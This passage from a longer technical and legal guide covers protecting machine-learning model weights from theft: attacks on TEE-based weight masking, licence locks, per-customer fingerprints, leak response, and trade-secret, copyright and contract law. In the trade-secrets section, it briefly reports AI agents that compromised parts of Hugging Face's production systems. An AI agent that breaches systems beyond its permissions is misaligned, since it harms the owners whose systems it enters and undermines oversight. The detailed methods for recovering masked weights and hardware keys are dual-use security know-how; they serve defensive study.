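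The experiments tested only the masks on the weights, not the other protections in the published designs. All the tasks were classification, so the experiments did not measure how well a stolen model would write text. But the stages that recover the weights do not depend on the task, and nothing suggests that they would fail on a larger model of the same type.

Changing keys often, though standard security advice, can help the attacker here because every change provides another copy to compare. Keeping the same masks is not safe either, as an attack on ArrowCloak had shown a month earlier.

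### Masking more directions

ArrowCloak's designers had already broken several earlier designs with ArrowMatch, an attack that matches column directions. To counter it, ArrowCloak changes the direction of each column by adding a multiple of one secret vector, which all the columns in a layer share. Its designers argued that recovering the weights would then be as hard as Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem that underlies some modern encryption.

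Liu and colleagues found that this argument runs in the wrong direction. ArrowCloak's designers rewrote their masking problem to resemble Learning with Errors. To prove that breaking ArrowCloak is at least as hard as solving Learning with Errors, they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors.

The shared direction is also easy to find with singular value decomposition, because every column contains some of it and it therefore dominates the masked weights. Liu and colleagues removed it, matched the columns with the public base model and rebuilt the weights. They needed only one masked copy, without any queries or training data. On BERT-Base the attack took 11.5 seconds. For three classification models, the rebuilt versions gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4 to 99.5% of test inputs.

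The owner could respond by masking more directions. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-Base with a task that has two possible answers:

| Masked directions | TEE's arithmetic, relative to doing all the protected multiplications itself | Agreement between rebuilt and original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 95.5% |
| 128 | 25% | 90.0% |
| 256 | 50% | 74.4% |
| 512 | 100% | 48.1% |

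With 512 directions, the stolen model does no better than random guessing, but the trusted execution environment then does as much arithmetic as it would without an accelerator.

Low-rank masks can offer some protection in principle. *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication* (Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson, 2026) studies them for matrices over finite fields, where arithmetic wraps around. When a rank-10 mask hides a matrix of random bits, an observer's chance of guessing a given bit is less than 50.05%, compared with 50% without seeing the masked matrix. That guarantee assumes the observer knows nothing about the matrix beforehand. If only one plausible matrix is close enough to the masked one, the observer can identify it. The result does not carry over directly to ordinary model weights, but the same problem arises there because the public base model gives the attacker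 a rough idea of what to expect.

The attack on ArrowCloak fails without that knowledge. When Liu and colleagues used a different public model with the victim's architecture, they matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the rebuilt model performed little better than random guessing. A model fine-tuned from a private base model would be much harder to attack this way, although few companies have a private base model.

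### A proposed repair

Zhou and colleagues propose two further operations that mix columns and rows. For a pair of columns w₁ and w₂, the TEE might release

c₁ = w₁ + 3w₂ and c₂ = 2w₁ + 7w₂.

The TEE can still recover the originals with little computation, since w₁ = 7c₁ − 3c₂ and w₂ = c₂ − 2c₁. But neither released column points in the same direction as an original, so comparing them one by one with the public model no longer works. The TEE also mixes the rows in a similar way and adjusts the input to match.

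Against this extended scheme, Collapse produced surrogates with an average accuracy of 62.2%, about the same as an attacker gets from the base model alone. Results varied by task. On one sentiment task, a surrogate of the smaller Qwen model reached 66.9%, compared with 51.2% from the base model, so the masked weights still helped the attacker. On the image task, the surrogate was 15 points worse than one built from the base model. An attacker who kept the better surrogate for each task would average about 65.6%.

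A more serious limitation, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, is that they did not adapt Collapse to the new scheme. Collapse looks for single columns, which the scheme no longer releases, so we would expect it to fail. An attacker who knew about the mixing would look for pairs. ArrowCloak also withstood the attack it was designed to stop, but Liu and colleagues broke it about a year later. An owner should not rely on the 62.2% until someone has seriously tried to break the extended scheme.

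All these schemes also cost more time than a count of multiplications suggests. In the researchers' prototype, the graphics chip needed about 0.26 milliseconds to multiply 768 tokens by a 768 by 768 layer, and the TEE then needed 5.93 milliseconds to remove a rank-2 mask. One of BERT-Base's 12 blocks took 903 milliseconds under the extended scheme:

- 139 milliseconds to apply the masks
- 5 milliseconds to compute on the graphics chip
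- 312 milliseconds to move data
- 447 milliseconds to recover the answers

ArrowCloak was no faster. The prototype ran in Python, so a finished product should be faster. But Bai and colleagues found that moving data between the TEE and the graphics chip was the main bottleneck on newer Intel hardware. Zhou and colleagues did not report how long the TEE would take to run a whole block alone, so it is unclear how much time the split saves.

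### Separating the secret before training

TEESlice avoids the need to hide fine-tuned weights from an attacker who has the public base model. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) introduced TEESlice and examined earlier designs that divide a model between a TEE and an accelerator. In those designs, the owner fine-tunes the whole public model on private data and then chooses which layers to protect, so the private data has already influenced layers on both sides of the split. An attacker can copy the exposed layers, fill the gaps with layers from the public model and fine-tune the result.

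*TEESlice* (2024), an extended account of the design, recommends that the owner divide the model before training. The public model stays unchanged and runs on the accelerator. The owner adds small private layers, called slices, trains only those and keeps them in the TEE. Nothing outside the TEE contains weights learned from the private data. The design assumes that the attacker knows which public model the owner used and how the slices fit into it.

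The numbers passing between the two parts still need protection, because an attacker who saw what entered and left a slice might work out its weights. TEESlice therefore masks these numbers with fresh random values, much as Slalom does. It also checks the accelerator's results.

Oesch and colleagues conclude that, in general, owners should decide what to put in the TEE based on what is secret and what the attacker already knows. Many earlier designs instead protected whichever layers took the fewest resources to protect.

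TEESlice does not apply to a model trained from scratch, because such a model has no public part to leave outside the TEE. Bai and colleagues built Phantom partly for that case. It adds decoy layers to the model and keeps the information needed to identify the real results inside the TEE. They report that Phantom withstood an attacker with 10% of the original training data, ten times the amount allowed in the Collapse tests, while TEESlice did not. So far the evidence for Phantom comes from its designers.

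### What another mask would have to hide

In the Collapse tests, four masks were little more of an obstacle than one, because each left most of the information about column directions intact and the attacker needed little else. Adding another mask of the same kind increases the TEE's work without hiding that information. A new measure is worth adding if it removes something the best known attack uses, such as column directions or the match with a public model. A different kind of measure, such as a contract or a query limit, is more likely to do this because it does not depend on the same algebra.

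The weld camera from earlier sections runs a fine-tuned public model, so its manufacturer faces this attacker. If the camera's processor has a TEE, the manufacturer could leave the public model on the accelerator and train small private slices to run inside the TEE. A competitor who copied everything outside the TEE would then get only the public model, which anyone can download. Before choosing this design, the manufacturer should check that the model with these slices finds faults as well as a fully fine-tuned one, and that the camera can still keep up with the production line.

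## Licence checks, fingerprints and revocation while the model is in use

In 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Its developer had shared the proprietary model privately with early customers (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, 2025). The developer, Mistral, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of its early access customers" (Liu, Shin and Wang, *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, 2026). Hiding the weights does not help once such an employee has a usable copy. A model that works only with the customer's key might have limited the damage, and a different mark in each customer's copy would have shown which one had leaked.

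### Checks that an attacker can cut out

The simplest licence check is a wrapper that verifies a signed permission and runs the model only if the signature is valid. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker who can read the program can find and delete this check. The attacker doesn't need to forge a signature, because the program contains the complete model.

MMGuard, a tool for Android apps, ties the model more closely to its app by adding branches to some of the model's layers. These branches give correct results only with a key that the app computes from its own signature, so a model copied into another app gets the wrong key and predicts badly. Huang and colleagues report that MMGuard worked on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to the start-up time. However, an attacker can get the key from the app's own code, as with MindSpore's secret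 value.

### Checks built into the computation

Song and colleagues built two versions of KeyObf, the obfuscation scheme that keeps part of each correction in an encrypted credential. One version only checks the credential, while the other also uses the secret numbers inside it in its calculations. Suppose a layer's output has to be multiplied by 8 to undo the scaling. The first version stores the 8 in the model. The second stores 0.4 in the model and 20 in the credential, so the output is 20 times too small without the credential.

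Neither version ran without a valid credential. When the researchers bypassed the check, the first version worked normally and the second gave invalid output. Building in the key added 0.33% to the running time.

But the secret numbers do not have to be exactly right. In one arrangement, the model kept at least 90% of its accuracy when all of them were about 20% too high or too low. Placing the corrections on the network's main path narrowed the tolerance to between 4.8% too low and 3.2% too high.

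Every customer also receives the same model and secret numbers, encrypted with a different key for each customer. A customer who extracts the numbers from memory can unlock the model for anyone, and cancelling that customer's credential would not prevent this. Song and colleagues assume that customers do not share their keys, and they leave revocation to future work.

OML, short for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", would require the owner's permission for every input. The user sends the owner a short code computed from the input, and the owner returns a signature. The model gives a good answer only if the input comes with its matching signature. The owner can charge for each use without seeing the user's data, but the model no longer works offline.

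Cheng and colleagues proved that no OML scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries, because the answers alone are enough to rebuild the model's function. Under standard assumptions from learning theory, the number of answers an attacker needs grows in proportion to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where *d* measures the complexity of the family of models, ε is the error the attacker will accept and δ is the chance of failure. Accepting half the error takes about four times as many answers. An owner therefore has to limit authorised queries even if the lock itself is perfect.

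A sufficiently strong form of program obfuscation would make OML possible in principle. Homomorphic encryption would also work but is still too slow for large language models. OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, penalises unreported use but does not block unauthorised use. Companies that host the model pay a deposit and promise to report every use. Testers send secret inputs to public services, and a host that returns the model's secret answer without having reported the query loses its deposit.

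### Models locked to a chip

A hardware-locked model needs a secret key stored in the chip. In HPNN, which Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava proposed in 2020, the owner trains the model with the key, so the weights work properly only on a chip that has it. Each key bit can determine whether the chip flips the sign of a neuron's total before applying ReLU.

Someone who copies a locked model's file to an ordinary chip gets poor answers. But Oesch and colleagues describe how other researchers recovered information about the key in 2024 without reading the key from the chip. Those researchers used the locked model's architecture and weights, and queries that returned output scores.

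A small example shows how scores can reveal a key. Suppose an input gives two neurons totals of 3 and −2, and the model's score is twice the first neuron's output plus five times the second's. There are four possible keys:

| Signs the chip flips | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 × 3 + 5 × 0 = 6 |
| First only | 2 × 0 + 5 × 0 = 0 |
| Second only | 2 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 16 |
| Both | 2 × 0 + 5 × 2 = 10 |

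Anyone with the weights can calculate this table, so a single score from a genuine device reveals both bits. A real network has too many bits to try every combination, so an attacker would have to work on a few neurons at a time. The risk of this attack is another reason not to return raw scores.

### Putting a different mark in each copy

The first model watermarks date from 2017 and 2018. Uchida and colleagues hid ownership information in a model's weights, and Adi and colleagues trained a model to respond distinctively to secret inputs. To trace a leak to one customer, the owner needs a fingerprint instead.

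Training a separate model for each customer would cost too much. PPMoE, the method that Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, trains the parts of the fingerprint once and combines them differently for each customer. It is designed for mixture-of-experts models, in which a component called the router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, or experts. It works as follows:

1. The owner gives each customer a code of 16 digits, each from 0 to 3. This allows about 4.3 billion codes.
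2. The owner trains 64 small sets of weight changes, one for each possible value of each digit. Every digit has a secret trigger text. When a prompt begins with that text, the weight changes steer the router towards one rarely used expert, which differs for each value.
3. For a new customer, the owner adds the 16 sets that spell out the customer's code to the model. No further training is necessary.
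4. To read a suspect copy, the owner enters the 16 triggers and observes which experts the router chooses.

If the suspect model is available only through an API, the owner can build candidate copies and compare their answers with the suspect's. With 128 queries that returned only text, Liu and colleagues recovered the whole code in 234 of 240 tests and found no false matches in the unmarked models. The marked models kept 96.9% of the originals' accuracy on average, but the loss was sometimes larger. One model's score on school mathematics, for example, fell from 67.4% to 62.7%.

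THEMIS, a tool that Huang and colleagues discuss, can watermark the model in a phone app even after release. It makes the read-only model file writable and changes selected weights without retraining. It succeeded on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play, but accuracy could fall by up to 12.76% if the tool had no information about the labels. A thief may disrupt the watermark by converting the model to another format or changing how the app handles its inputs and outputs.

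### How many secret tests to run

Suppose each secret input has a probability *s* of still working in a stolen copy. If the inputs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* works is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

The owner needs at least ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − s) inputs to reach confidence C. Cheng and colleagues use the same formula for the chance of catching a host that fails to report some of its queries.

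| Chance that each input still works | Inputs for 95% confidence | For 99% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 20% | 14 | 21 | 31 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |

In the OML tests, roughly half or more of the fingerprints survived ordinary fine-tuning when the model contained no more than 2,000 of them. If fingerprints survived independently of one another, testing seven inputs would be enough for 99% confidence of finding at least one that still works. But fine-tuning that removes one fingerprint often removes similar ones too, so an owner should prepare more than seven and vary them.

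Testing more inputs also makes it more likely that an unrelated model will match by accident. If an unrelated model gives the secret answer to 0.1% of the inputs, 44 inputs produce at least one match 4.3% of the time. Requiring two matches lowers this false-accusation rate to about 0.09%. But if each input has a 10% chance of producing a match on a real copy, requiring two matches also lowers the chance of recognising the copy from 99% to 94%.

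Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, set their threshold by first measuring innocent models. Their method, PROSE, trains a model to phrase its conclusions on one subject, such as mathematics, according to private patterns of meaning. The owner asks ordinary questions on that subject and counts how many answers fit a pattern. From tests on unmarked models, the researchers estimated that at most 2.95% of an innocent model's answers would fit. For 100 questions and a false-accusation rate of at most 1 in 1,000, their threshold is

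100 × 0.0295 + √((100/2) × ln 1000) ≈ 21.5,

which they round up to 22. The owner claims a match only if more than 22 answers fit. This is cautious, since an exact calculation with the same 2.95% gives less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of even ten accidental matches.

The calculation depends on the 2.95% figure, which could be too low for a model trained on unusual data. Unrelated models can also agree because they learned the same public facts, as *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) notes. An owner who scans many models needs a stricter threshold than one that falsely matches about 1 in 1,000 unrelated models. *Membership is Ownership* (2026), which studies image generators, also reports results at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

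A false accusation can cause needless legal proceedings and damage both companies' reputations. *LiteGuard* (2026) therefore recommends treating a match as evidence that needs further testing, not as proof of copying.

### What survives changes to the model

Published results conflict on whether fingerprints survive fine-tuning. Instructional Fingerprinting, an older method, trains a model to give set replies to secret prompts. *DNF* (2026) reports that all of the method's fingerprints survived two further rounds of training on up to 5,000 examples each. *KinGuard* (2026) found the method unreliable after training on sets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), none of the fingerprints survived fine-tuning on French conversations in two smaller models, and 40% survived in a larger one. A watermark tied to a whole subject survived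 in all three models.

The amount and type of training probably explain much of the difference, so an owner should test a fingerprint with the kind of fine-tuning its customers do. PPMoE's routing test still read at least 98% of the code's digits after fine-tuning, but that training lasted only 300 steps.

Quantization does less harm. When Liu and colleagues rounded the marked weights to 4 bits, they could read at least 84.4% of the code's digits from the model's answers. With access to the weights, they could read the whole code at 3 bits, and also at 2 bits with two of the three rounding methods. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also reports that its fingerprints survived quantization and that most survived fine-tuning.

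A mark can survive distillation only if it is in the model's answers. The PROSE mark carried over to a surrogate model even when only 5% of the surrogate's training data concerned the marked subject. It also passed all 57 of Sun and colleagues' main tests, which included quantization and fine-tuning, with no false matches. The models in those tests had only 3 to 7 billion weights.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, mark the choice of words instead. At each step, a secret key puts a fixed share γ of all tokens on a "green list", and the model slightly favours those tokens. A surrogate trained on its answers picks up the same preference. If a suspect model chooses green tokens at a rate *g* in *n* separate tests, the chance that an innocent model would do so is at most

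exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

For example, with γ = 0.5 and g = 0.52, 1,000 tests give a bound of 45%, which is too high to prove anything, but 10,000 tests give 0.03%. Xu and colleagues favour the green tokens that a surrogate is most likely to learn. On school mathematics, this lowered the bound from 9% to 1%, and the original model was no less accurate than with a standard watermark. A 1% chance of error is still too high to justify an accusation without other evidence.

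All these tests are easier for a fingerprint to survive than an attack by a thief who is trying to defeat it. Nasery and colleagues tested ten fingerprinting methods against a hostile host that had the weights and controlled the API. Their attacks defeated most of the methods almost completely while keeping the model useful. PROSE and PPMoE came later, and most of the evidence for them so far comes from their own designers.

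### Comparing several copies

Customers who pool their copies can average the weights to blur the fingerprints. If four customers do this and three of their fingerprint codes share the same first digit, the averaged model contains the weight changes for that digit at three-quarters strength and those for the fourth customer's digit at one-quarter strength. An owner with access to the weights can measure these proportions and look for a group of customers whose codes would produce them.

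PPMoE assigns codes at random in a way that makes such groups easier to identify. The largest groups in which Liu and colleagues identified every member were:

| Code | 100 customers | 1,000 customers | 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 digits with 4 values | 5 | 2 | None |
| 16 digits with 4 values | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 12 digits with 16 values | 64 | 50 | 20 |

As the number of customers grows, more groups of them could have produced the same average. The method makes no accusation when the evidence is ambiguous. The tests covered only averaging, so the table does not show how well the codes resist a more selective way of combining copies.

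*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method for image generators that alters the copies so that a model combined from several of them no longer works, which removes the need to trace anyone.

### Managing many devices

Fingerprints help after a leak, but an owner with thousands of devices also needs to stop one stolen device from endangering the rest. Oesch and colleagues recommend giving each device its own credentials with limited powers, and letting no device sign updates for others. They cite Verkada, a security-camera company whose failings included not requiring unique, complex passwords. In 2021 hackers gained access to 150,000 of its customers' live cameras.

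Owners can also put a different version of the model on each device, so that an attack developed on one is less likely to work on another. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents VeilNN, which makes these versions by adding neurons, slightly changing the weights and rearranging layers. VeilNN reduced the success of attacks developed on another device by 49% on average and by up to 81%.

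Many attacks therefore still carried over between versions. Oesch and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink as an attacker captures more devices, and want researchers to report results for different numbers of captured devices. The owner also has to test and update every version. A stolen version still works, so VeilNN does little for an owner mainly worried about copying.

To detect tampering, the owner can send devices test inputs with known answers. A wrong answer suggests that someone has replaced or altered the model. But a compromised device may recognise the tests and answer them correctly, and a thief who has extracted the model already knows the right answers. The tests are most useful for finding a fault or backdoor in an official update, because such an update would pass attestation.

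Revocation stops future updates and keys, but it cannot recall stolen weights and may not reach a device that stays offline. A licence that expires unless renewed takes effect even on an offline device, though an attacker with privileged access may be able to set the device's clock back to avoid the expiry.

Short licences can also harm honest customers. If the weld camera's licence lasted a day, an internet failure could stop a production line. A 60-day licence with a warning after 30 days would make this less likely, but a stolen camera might keep working for two months. Oesch and colleagues warn that shutting down a heart monitor unnecessarily could do as much harm as an attack. The owner should decide in advance what each device may keep doing while it cannot renew its licence.

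### When a leak is suspected

1. Save the evidence before contacting anyone. Download the suspect file and record its hash, or keep dated copies of every query and answer. For a rival's weld camera, buy one through a normal shop and keep the receipt.
2. Find out what has leaked. An encrypted file, usable weights and a surrogate model need different responses. If the suspect weights are available, compare them directly, because this is usually more reliable than testing answers.
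3. Run the fingerprint test with a threshold chosen beforehand, and run the same test on several unrelated models. Use only some of the secret inputs, since the other party may record and block them.
4. Treat a customer's fingerprint as a lead. It identifies a copy, but someone may have stolen that copy from the customer. Check access records and ask a second person to repeat the test before making an accusation, particularly if the result may become evidence in court.
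5. Revoke the credentials of the affected device or customer and replace any key it shared with others. If a key for signing updates may have leaked, stop all updates until the devices trust a new one. Keep safety-critical devices running in a restricted mode.
6. Assume that the thief can study the weights. If the model detects fraud or forbidden images, test whether attacks built from the leaked copy work on the other devices, and replace the model if they do.
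7. Close the route the thief used before sending out a new version. Give the new copies fresh fingerprints and secret test inputs, because the old ones may no longer be secret.

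## Legal rights and contract terms

An owner who uses a fingerprint to find a leaked copy still needs a legal claim against whoever has it. Model owners have fewer claims than makers of ordinary software, mainly because copyright may not cover weights. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* cites lawyers who say AI companies are turning to trade secret suits partly because other intellectual property law gives AI technology little protection.

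### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify if rivals do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. The EU's test is nearly the same, and *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026) traces it to the TRIPS agreement, which sets minimum standards for intellectual property in world trade. Owners do not register trade secrets, and protection lasts as long as the information stays secret.

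Weights that their owner has never published fit the definition of a trade secret well. For a fine-tuned public model, only the changes qualify. Dubey notes that a combination of public parts can also be a trade secret if people in the field do not know the combination. An owner still has to tell a court exactly what it claims. "Our AI model" is too vague, so an inventory of the model's separate secrets is better.

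Defendants contest whether the material they copied was a trade secret. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, went on trial in January 2026 for stealing AI trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), his lawyer argued that the documents he had copied did not meet the legal definition, but the jury later convicted him.

Neither the American statute nor the EU directive lists which measures count as reasonable. Dubey describes the requirement as a duty of self-help that covers contracts, technology and organisation, and reports that national courts in the EU differ in how strictly they apply it. A technical measure can therefore have legal value even if a privileged attacker could defeat it. Encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to approved machines shows that the owner treated the weights as secret, and makes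 it harder for a defendant to argue that anyone could readily have discovered them. An owner that ships weights to millions of phones in a standard, unencrypted file has a much weaker case on both points.

Measures to protect a trade secret do not have to succeed for the law to protect it. Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account over about a year, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Google's controls did not stop him, but the material still qualified for protection.

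The measures that count as reasonable are also likely to change with technology. After AI agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, Nealon's *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue* advised companies to examine their agents' permissions and technical limits. An owner that restricts its engineers' access to the weights but lets a coding agent read the same folder may struggle to show that its measures are reasonable.

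The owner should keep dated proof of how it protected the model: signed confidentiality agreements, the list of people and programs with access, key-release logs, and the security settings of each version it shipped. A court may ask about a version several years old, and the engineers who built it may have left by then.

### Reverse engineering a purchased product

Under the U.S. Code, reverse engineering is not an "improper means" of acquiring a trade secret. A competitor that buys a weld camera in a shop, opens it and reads the model's weights has probably not misappropriated them. The answer would be different if it had stolen the camera or lied to get it, because the statute lists theft and misrepresentation as improper means.

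The statute also lists breach of "a duty to maintain secrecy", which a contract can create. A licence should therefore forbid the customer from extracting the weights and require the customer to keep them confidential. If it only forbids reverse engineering, the owner can sue for breach of contract, but a court might not find the duty of secrecy required for a trade secret claim.

Under the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product is also lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", though the law may limit such agreements.

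Article 3 of the European Union's trade secrets directive allows people to disassemble and test a product that is available to the public. It also allows them to do this with a product they lawfully possess, provided that no valid duty restricts them. Read literally, that condition applies only to the second case, so a ban in the terms of sale for a product that anyone can buy might not make extraction unlawful under trade secret law.

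The camera's manufacturer would therefore be in a stronger position if it leased cameras to named factories under signed agreements. A factory that buys a camera can resell it to a competitor that never agreed to the manufacturer's terms.

### Copyright in the weights

Copyright covers the inference code, which programmers write, and may cover a sufficiently creative prompt. Whether it covers weights is unsettled. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US copyright law probably does not protect weights.

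Model weights may not qualify for copyright because they may lack a human author. The US Copyright Office requires a human to have exercised creative control over a work. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the model's billions of weights. Henderson and Lemley compare the developer to someone who writes a prompt for an image generator. The Office does not usually accept writing a prompt as authorship of the image.

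The other objection to copyright in model weights is that they are functional. US copyright excludes procedures, processes and systems, and weights are useful because of what they make a computer do. An owner can reply that copyright protects machine code, which is also functional and unreadable. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler produces machine code from source code that people wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights in any form.

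European law raises similar problems. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* calls the functional objection the hardest to overcome, but says that high-level control of training could perhaps make someone an author. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) also calls the trainers' claim to authorship an open question.

An owner might instead argue that the weights contain copies of its own copyrighted training data. Most large developers would be reluctant to say so, because authors and publishers make the same argument against them. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if a model contains a copy of somebody else's book, creating the model infringes copyright, and so does downloading its weights to a company's server.

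In November 2025, two European courts reached different results on whether an AI model contains copies of its training data. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorised. The High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because its weights did not store the images used in training. Both were first-instance decisions, and they concerned different models and laws. The weld-camera company owns its photographs, so the argument that a model contains copies poses less risk to it, but to rely on that argument it would have to show that its model had memorised some of the photographs.

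Meta sent copyright takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but Henderson and Lemley report that it eventually gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests. An owner can still use its licence to claim copyright in the weights, since it loses nothing by doing so, but the rest of the licence should not depend on that claim.

### Bans on breaking a technical lock

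The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and selling tools for doing so. Encrypting a model file would normally count as such a measure. But if the file contains only weights and copyright does not protect them, the ban does not apply.

A federal appeals court reached this result in a case about printer cartridges, *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004). Lexmark used an authentication check to stop its printers from accepting other companies' toner cartridges, and Static Control sold chips that imitated the correct response. The court found that a short program on the cartridge was probably not copyrightable, so the DMCA did not protect it. The printer's own program was copyrightable, but anyone who bought the printer could read it directly from the printer's memory, so the check did not control access to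 it.

The case gives model owners a reason to encrypt the inference code together with the weights, because anyone who decrypts the package also gains access to a copyrighted program. The defendant could reply that it wanted only the weights, which copyright does not protect, and the result might depend on the court. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), the Federal Circuit required a reasonable connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement for locks that control access. The DMCA also has exceptions for making programs work together, for encryption research and for security testing.

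Henderson and Lemley conclude that the DMCA and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, offer model owners only limited recourse. The hacking statute suits a case where an outsider breaks into the owner's servers, but it is harder to use against a hospital that reads the memory of its own machine.

EU law could give some owners a better argument. Its 2001 copyright directive protects technical locks on copyrighted works and on databases covered by a special EU right. If that right covers model weights, the directive's ban on bypassing locks could apply even if copyright does not cover them.

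### The database right and patents

The EU database right belongs to EU companies and residents who have invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. For 15 years, they can prevent others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the database. Wolters Kluwer argues that a weights file could qualify. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "database" broadly enough to include a topographical map. It considers whether the contents have value to any interested third party, and weights plainly do.

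The type of investment is a bigger obstacle. In a 2004 case about lists of horse races, the court held that money spent on finding and organising existing data counts, but money spent on creating data does not. Training appears to create the weights. Wolters Kluwer argues that the weights represent information already in the training data, so training organises that information.

Treating each weight as a separate item is also a problem, because the court has said that the items in a database must keep their value when separated from one another. A single measurement taken from a map is still useful to a reader, but a single weight taken from a model has hardly any value. The argument for the database right is therefore possible but weak, and the right is unavailable to an American developer.

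If the claim succeeded, it would help model owners. Someone who fine-tuned a stolen model would still be reusing a substantial part of it, and the owner might get a new 15-year term with each substantial investment in retraining.

Patents protect inventions, such as a new way to compress a model, rather than a particular set of weights. They last 20 years from filing and, unlike trade secret law, apply even to a rival that develops the same method independently. But patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, so the owner gives up secrecy. The owner may also be unable to tell what method a rival uses inside a closed product. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the US Federal Circuit rejected patent claims that merely applied established machine learning to a new kind of data. The weld-camera company would probably fail on that ground if it tried to patent using a standard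 image classifier on welds.

### Terms for a licensed model

Since the weights may have no property right beyond trade secrecy, the contract has to do more of the work than it does for ordinary software. The company that licenses its X-ray model to a hospital might use these terms:

| Clause | Term for the X-ray model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted machines | The hospital runs the model only on the servers listed by processor identity | Matches the allow-list used for key release |
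| Extraction | The hospital keeps the weights and keys confidential and does not decrypt, copy or reverse engineer them | Creates a duty of secrecy |
| Outputs | The hospital may use answers for treatment and research, but not to train a model for the same task | Makes a surrogate model a breach |
| Audit and logs | The hospital keeps access and maintenance logs for three years and allows inspections, including at short notice after a suspected leak | Provides evidence |
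| Physical access | Only named technicians open the server, in pairs, and the hospital reports each opening | Deals with interposers, which attestation may not detect |
| Deletion | When the licence ends, the hospital deletes every copy, including backups, and certifies this in writing | Makes keeping a copy a breach |
| Damages | The usual limit on liability does not apply to deliberate extraction | Prevents a very small award |
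| Governing law | The contract names one country's law and a court or arbitrator, and either side may seek an urgent order elsewhere | Avoids a dispute about where to sue |

Software contracts often limit each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous year. If the hospital pays $50,000 a year and the model cost $5 million to develop, such a limit would let the company recover at most 1% of that cost, even if it won its case. The parties can also agree in advance on a sum owed for extraction, but US courts generally refuse to enforce a sum meant as a punishment, so the company should keep a record of how it estimated its loss.

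The three-year period for keeping logs comes from the U.S. Code, which requires an owner to sue within three years of when it discovered a misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. If an owner has audit rights but never reads the logs, the three years to sue may begin without its noticing.

Logs should record who opened the server, changed its software or requested a key. They do not need to include patients' scans or the model's answers, and a hospital is more likely to accept an audit that leaves those out.

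The deletion clause is weak because the owner cannot confirm that no copy remains. If the hospital has only ever held encrypted weights, withdrawing the key protects the model better than a deletion certificate does. The certificate is still useful because, if a copy is found later, the owner can prove both a breach and a false statement.

The company also needs agreements with its own staff. Under US law, if a confidentiality agreement omits a notice about whistleblowers' legal immunity, the employer cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee or contractor who signed it, even if the employer proves the theft.

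### Rights that an EU contract cannot remove

A clause that forbids all reverse engineering may be partly void in the EU. The EU's 2009 Software Directive allows a lawful user to decompile a program without permission if this is indispensable for making another program work with it and the information needed is not already readily available. The user may decompile only the necessary parts and may not use the results to write a program that is substantially similar in expression. A contract cannot remove this right, or the right to observe and test a program while using it normally.

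In *Top System* (2021), the Court of Justice decided that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it works. The contract can regulate how the purchaser does this but cannot rule it out.

Suppose a factory wants the weld camera to send its results to the factory's control system. If the manufacturer has not documented the connection, the factory may decompile the relevant code to learn how it works. But it may not use this right to copy the fault-detection model into a rival camera. The manufacturer can remove most of the need for decompilation by publishing the interface, which reveals nothing about the weights.

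The right to decompile covers the weights only if they are part of a "computer program", which is unclear. If they are, the owner may gain software copyright but cannot ban every kind of decompilation. Otherwise, the owner loses that route to copyright but has more freedom to forbid extraction by contract. A clause that bans reverse engineering "except where the law does not permit this restriction" is safer than an absolute ban because it allows for either answer.

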